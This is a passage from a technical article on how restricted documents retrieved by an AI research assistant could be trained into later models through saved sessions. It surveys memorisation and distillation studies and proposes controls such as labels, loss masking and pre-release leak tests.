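| No training or documents | 16.5% | 61.9% | 31.2% | 16.7% |
| Training on the answers alone | 78.2% | 90.2% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Context distillation | 85.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 77.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.1% | 97.1% | 94.8% | 81.3% |

Training on the answers alone most closely matches the engineer's mistake, and it gave the model 80% to 88% of the improvement that retrieval gave. Using answers from a different model made little difference. Llama 3 8B scored 75.9% on the Amazon questions after training on its own answers and 75.6% after training on those of a 70B model from the same family. So a lab's next model could probably learn from its predecessor's sessions. Han and colleagues found that models learn much more from answers that include an explanation, and a good research assistant explains its answers.

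A secret that enters training by accident would usually be repeated far less. Kujanpää and colleagues generated about 30,000 training questions for each collection, or 150 per text, and this model went through them five times. A write-up with 20 readers may never appear in 150 highly rated sessions. Reinforcement learning could reach that number more easily, because a model that attempts a task 16 times in each of ten passes produces 160 sessions about the same documents.

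In *Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) used nearly the same steps that could accidentally train retrieved secrets into a model. They had GPT-4o write short hints based on an agent's failed sessions, and gave the agent three relevant hints at the start of each new task. They then kept the successful sessions, deleted the hints from them and trained an adapter on what remained. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a 14B model originally completed 79.9% of tasks, and 82.1% with hints. After training on the sessions with the hints removed, it completed 91.0% without hints, compared with 85.4% after training on successful sessions that had never used hints.

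The model had therefore learned something from text that the researchers removed. But the hints were general advice, such as opening a container before putting something in it. Each result also comes from a single training run, and the gap between the two trained versions is about 15 tasks out of 268.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had models write down lessons from their own earlier solutions, then trained those lessons into the weights. The student model writes an answer without the lessons, and a teacher model that can read them gives its own probabilities for each token. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, a 4B model solved 9.4% of puzzles before training, 48.4% with the best set of lessons in its input, and 53.9% after training, without the lessons. Training used 6,400 examples, in 50 batches of 128. The invented lab's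 assistant writes that many answers in a day if it makes three searches per answer.

This version needs no saved answers, because the student learns the information from the teacher's probabilities. A lab could delete every transcript and still train a secret into the student by letting the teacher read restricted documents.

Some research suggests that the transfer is less reliable than these scores imply. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which information specific to one problem might not transfer reliably to a student that later lacked it. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, and found cases where the trained model had not fully absorbed the original text, because it still benefited from having that text in its input. The result of a single experiment is also specific to one problem, so a model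 that sees it in one session may remember little, but the tests with 150 questions per text show that repetition can make a model remember more.

### What experiments have measured directly

None of these studies trained on the logs of a real workplace assistant, so the full path from a restricted document to the next model is inferred from deliberate training. A few experiments have measured parts of that path.

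In the most direct study, *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) planted *canaries*, examples with invented secrets, in fine-tuning data. In one experiment, each canary was a bank customer's request with a made-up name and a four-digit code. The target reply always contained the code, and only the reply counted toward the training loss. In some training runs the request also included the code, while in others the researchers replaced the code in the request with "[redacted]". Afterwards, they gave the model the request without the code and measured the probability it assigned to the correct code.

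They measured this by *exposure*. If the right code comes in place $r$ when the model ranks all $n$ candidates, its exposure is

$$\log_2 n - \log_2 r.$$

With 10,000 possible codes, a code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1, which is typical of a model that has not memorized the code. The researchers ran a similar test with screenshots and longer codes, which they ranked among 20,000 candidates.

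| Model and task | Code visible in the training input | Appearances in training | Median exposure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank requests | Yes | 64 | below 1.2 | 13.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, bank requests | No | 16 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | Yes | 128 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots | No | 4 | 14.3 | 14.3 |

The models learned to copy the code when it was visible and remembered almost nothing, but had to memorise it when it wasn't. The engineer in the example created the second, more dangerous condition by cutting the retrieved passages and keeping the answers. Someone might make the same cut thinking it protects the documents.

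*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage when only the teacher model has access to the sensitive material. Student models learned mathematics, medicine and programming from a teacher that had the reference answers, but they had only the questions themselves. The researchers then tried to identify which records had been used in training. Across 15 students, their attack scored a training record higher than an unused one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

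Like the membership tests on document stores, this attack can only check for a record the attacker already has. In the main version, the attacker can also see the student's token probabilities and train comparison models on similar data.

Secrets can also leak when they appear only in the inputs. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. Patients' names were not part of the desired output. They tested each model by giving it the text before a name and the name's first letter. A 1B model gave 25 correct completions before training and 91 afterwards, covering only 15 different names each time. An 8B model's correct completions fell from 83 to 48. The study was designed to compare ways of reducing memorisation, not to test which tokens should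 count toward the loss. Its best defence reduced direct memorisation by only about 40%.

There is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that training on harmless facts can make a model reveal more of the private data it had already memorised, in this case Enron employees' email addresses. This differs from learning a new secret during reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a secret that seemed inaccessible after one stage of training could resurface after the next.

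### Deciding which sessions to keep

The simplest control is not to keep transcripts. German says that secure systems for government work often delete questions and answers at the end of a session so that classified information can't reach later training. He also warns that documents given to a commercial model could end up in its future training, or in a temporary cache that the provider may be able to see. He doesn't name a provider that does this, and terms can differ between products. A lab that uses an outside model should check its current contract for how long the provider keeps sessions, who can read them, whether it may train on them, and whether clicking a rating button changes any of this.

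An AI lab that uses its own models sets these rules itself, and it has a strong reason to keep the data. Jane Street recorded its developers' workspaces throughout the day to get training examples. Deleting sessions also removes the queries and answers that investigators need to trace a leak. Deletion comes too late if reinforcement learning uses sessions as they happen, or if someone has already pasted an answer into a wiki page that everyone can read.

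A less drastic option is to keep *separate stores* for sessions, an open one that ordinary training jobs can read and a restricted one that they can't. The assistant moves a session to the restricted store as soon as a search returns a restricted document, even if the answer doesn't cite it. This misses sessions in which an engineer types a secret from memory, because no search takes place. It also sorts sessions crudely. The average document in the invented lab has only 20 readers, so most research sessions would end up in the restricted store, where no one could train on them.

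*Labels* let the lab choose more finely which sessions to train on. The search service already has a list of the documents it fetched, so it can attach their identifiers and ACLs to the transcript. The lab can then apply the every-document rule to sessions, so it could train a model for a team of 25 on any session whose documents all 25 may read. The session about the diverged run has only four permitted readers, so the lab would leave it out of every team's model. For a model it plans to sell, the lab could use only sessions based entirely on public documents.

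Anything the lab makes from a transcript needs the transcript's label, whether it is a pair of rated answers, a practice task, a test question or a synthetic text. The engineer's file would lose the label because it has only two columns, one for questions and one for answers. Training software should therefore reject any example without a label, just as a document store should hide a chunk with an empty ACL. Labels still won't cover secrets that people type, and they will repeat any mistakes in the original ACLs.

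### Masking and rewriting

If the lab does train on sessions that contain retrieved text, it can exclude that text from the loss. This is called *loss masking*. For a transcript with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's own words and 0 for the retrieved text and everything else in the input. Without the mask, the model would learn to predict the write-up word by word. With it, the model can still read the write-up during training but gets no reward for predicting it.

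However, the answer still contains the finding and counts toward the loss. In the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, this did little harm while the source stayed visible, but it won't always be visible in real transcripts. Training software often cuts long sessions to fit a maximum length. If it removes the beginning, the write-up may disappear while the answer remains, so the model has to memorise the finding.

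An answer may also be a conclusion that the model can't simply copy. The researchers simulated this by showing the model an altered code, from which it had to work out the original. Reversing the characters barely affected memorisation. Reversing them in blocks of eight and shifting each one by four places raised median exposure to 8.8 after four appearances, compared with 14.3 when they hid the code completely. To explain the diverged run, the model has to combine two documents. That probably falls somewhere between copying and memorising, but nobody has measured where.

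Before training, the lab could check that each example's input still contains the source of every restricted statement in the answer, and drop examples that fail this check. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that low exposure in their tests does not guarantee privacy in general. The training files would contain the full retrieved passages, so they would need the same protection as the document store.

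*Rewriting* removes the secret from the answer as well. Another model could turn the explanation of the diverged run into general advice, such as "check whether the restart raised the learning rate before you examine the data". The hints in the household tests were also general, since GPT-4o had to use placeholders for specific objects, and the agent still improved. Rewriting could therefore preserve some of an engineer's know-how without revealing her results.

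But a lesson can be general and still secret. "Be careful with high learning rates at low precision" would save a competitor some trouble, but a program that looks for numbers and project names would pass it. The rewriting model also has to read the original session, so its own transcript becomes restricted. And if it removes the secret from the input but misses it in the answer, the result is worse than not rewriting.

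All of these controls are most likely to exclude or weaken the sessions that could teach a model the most. Sessions that explain why an experiment failed tend to draw on recent logs and write-ups that few people may read. Many of the sessions that use only documents open to everyone will probably be about booking the cluster or fixing ordinary bugs. A model trained on those might get better at office support but learn very little about research.

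The lab can still use the restricted sessions by indexing them with their labels. If one of the four people allowed to read both sources asks about a similar failure next year, the assistant can retrieve the earlier session. A team could also train an adapter on its own sessions, under the same every-document rule.

### Checking a new model for old secrets

Since every control has gaps, the lab should test each new model before releasing it, using closed-book questions whose answers appear only in restricted documents. It should ask the previous model the same questions and check whether the new model does better. The previous model must not have trained on the sessions under suspicion.

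The comparison matters because a model can give the right answer without having trained on it. The 1B model in the hospital tests completed 25 names correctly before it had trained on the records, presumably because some names are common. Similarly, $3 \times 10^{-4}$ is a popular learning rate, so a model might suggest it without having learned it from the write-up.

The invented lab could write 400 questions about restricted documents that appear in the saved sessions. It should check that the answers aren't in public papers or on its own open pages, and that the old model can answer each question when given the document. It also needs 400 similar questions about restricted documents that don't appear in any session. If the new model improves equally on both sets, it has probably become better at guessing, or the leak came from somewhere other than the sessions.

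Suppose each model gets 2% of the first set right by luck, and on different questions, so that they disagree on 4%. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04}{400}} = 0.01,$$

or four questions. The lab could set its threshold for concern at a net gain of eight questions, which is two percentage points. If nothing has leaked, the new model will reach this by chance only about 3% of the time. If training has raised its true score by four points and the models disagree on 6% of questions, the test will detect this about 96% of the time. With 100 questions, the lab would need a threshold of four points to avoid false alarms as well, and would miss the same leak about half the time.

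A serious leak may still barely change the average. If the new model has learned four secrets perfectly and nothing else, its score rises by only one point. Someone should read every answer that has become correct. Even one detail that nobody could guess, such as an unreleased codename, is enough reason to delay the release if the new model gives it repeatedly and the old model never does. Asking each question in several wordings makes the test less likely to miss a secret, and both models should get the same wordings.

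For the most important facts, the lab could also list 1,024 plausible answers and check where each model ranks the right one by probability. If the right answer moves from 64th place to second, its exposure rises from 4 to 9, even if the model never outputs it. This could be an early warning that further training would make the model output the secret.

The lab has to run the check on each finished model, after all stages of training, because a reassuring result from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. In the canary tests on bank requests, exposure depended on both when the codes appeared and how the learning rate changed. With a constant learning rate, codes that appeared eight times early in training had a median exposure of 3.7, and those that appeared late had 13.3. When the learning rate fell during training, the order reversed, with 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for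 late ones.

Planting canaries (invented codes) in restricted documents would make the check more precise, because nobody can guess them. But canaries can affect each other. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared that often, and reached the maximum of 13.3 when the researchers mixed in others that appeared more often. If a lab plants many canaries, part of the risk it measures may therefore come from the canaries themselves.

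The lab can also test for memorisation by showing the new model a copy of the write-up with a different learning rate. A model that relies on retrieval will give the substituted number. If it gives the original instead, it has apparently memorised that number and may also ignore real corrections to the document.

If the new model fails the check, the safest response is to retrain it from a clean version, leaving out the suspect sessions, because unlearning often leaves knowledge that later training can restore. The 400 questions and answers are a compact collection of the lab's secrets, so only a few people should be able to run the check. Its transcripts must also stay out of the training data, or the next model will learn the answers from them.
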